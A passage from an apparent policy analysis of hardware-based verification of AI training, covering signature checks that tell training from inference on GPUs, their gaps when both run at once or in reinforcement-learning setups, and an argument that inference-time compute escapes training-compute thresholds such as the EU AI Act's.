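An agreement can reduce this problem by confining permitted training to named chips and keeping a separate reference for chips that only run inference. If the same GPUs alternate between generation and training updates, the verifier could keep a reference for each and switch between them according to the declared schedule. Training during a generation phase should then still cause an alarm, though Kimpson didn't test this. Neither method separates the jobs when both run at once on the same GPU. Requiring separate pools would use more GPU time. The increase would vary with the workload, but the 30% in the Thomson comparison gives an idea of its size.

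### When training and inference are no longer a useful boundary

A broader objection to looking for training at all comes from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which argues that models increasingly gain abilities after training. Models can reason for longer or try a problem many times, developers can connect them to tools and memory, and compression can fit strong models onto consumer hardware. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that uses more compute each time it runs. The second model would stay below the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act, which places no obligation on inference compute.

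The physical signatures of training and inference may also converge. Ansari warned of this in an earlier paper on hardware and said that classifiers depend on the signatures being distinct. CTRL is an example, since training and inference share the chip at all times.

A signature check avoids part of this problem because it tests whether the chip is doing its declared work. The operator could declare training, inference or a mixture, and the verifier would look for departures from that declaration. Whether the declared work follows the rules is a separate question, as it is for Baker and colleagues.

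This reply is sound for detection, but it makes that separate question harder. If the risk comes from how people use a model, the parties need rules about declared inference, and a current probe can't show which questions the model answers. Ansari found no inference-time mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

In reinforcement learning, a GPU that only generates attempts for a training run elsewhere could match a reference for decode and raise no alarm. The verifier would have to check where the attempts go and how often new weights arrive. A chatbot's weights may stay the same for weeks, while a chip in a reinforcement-learning run needs new ones every few updates. For an 8-billion-parameter model, each full replacement is 16 gigabytes of incoming data.
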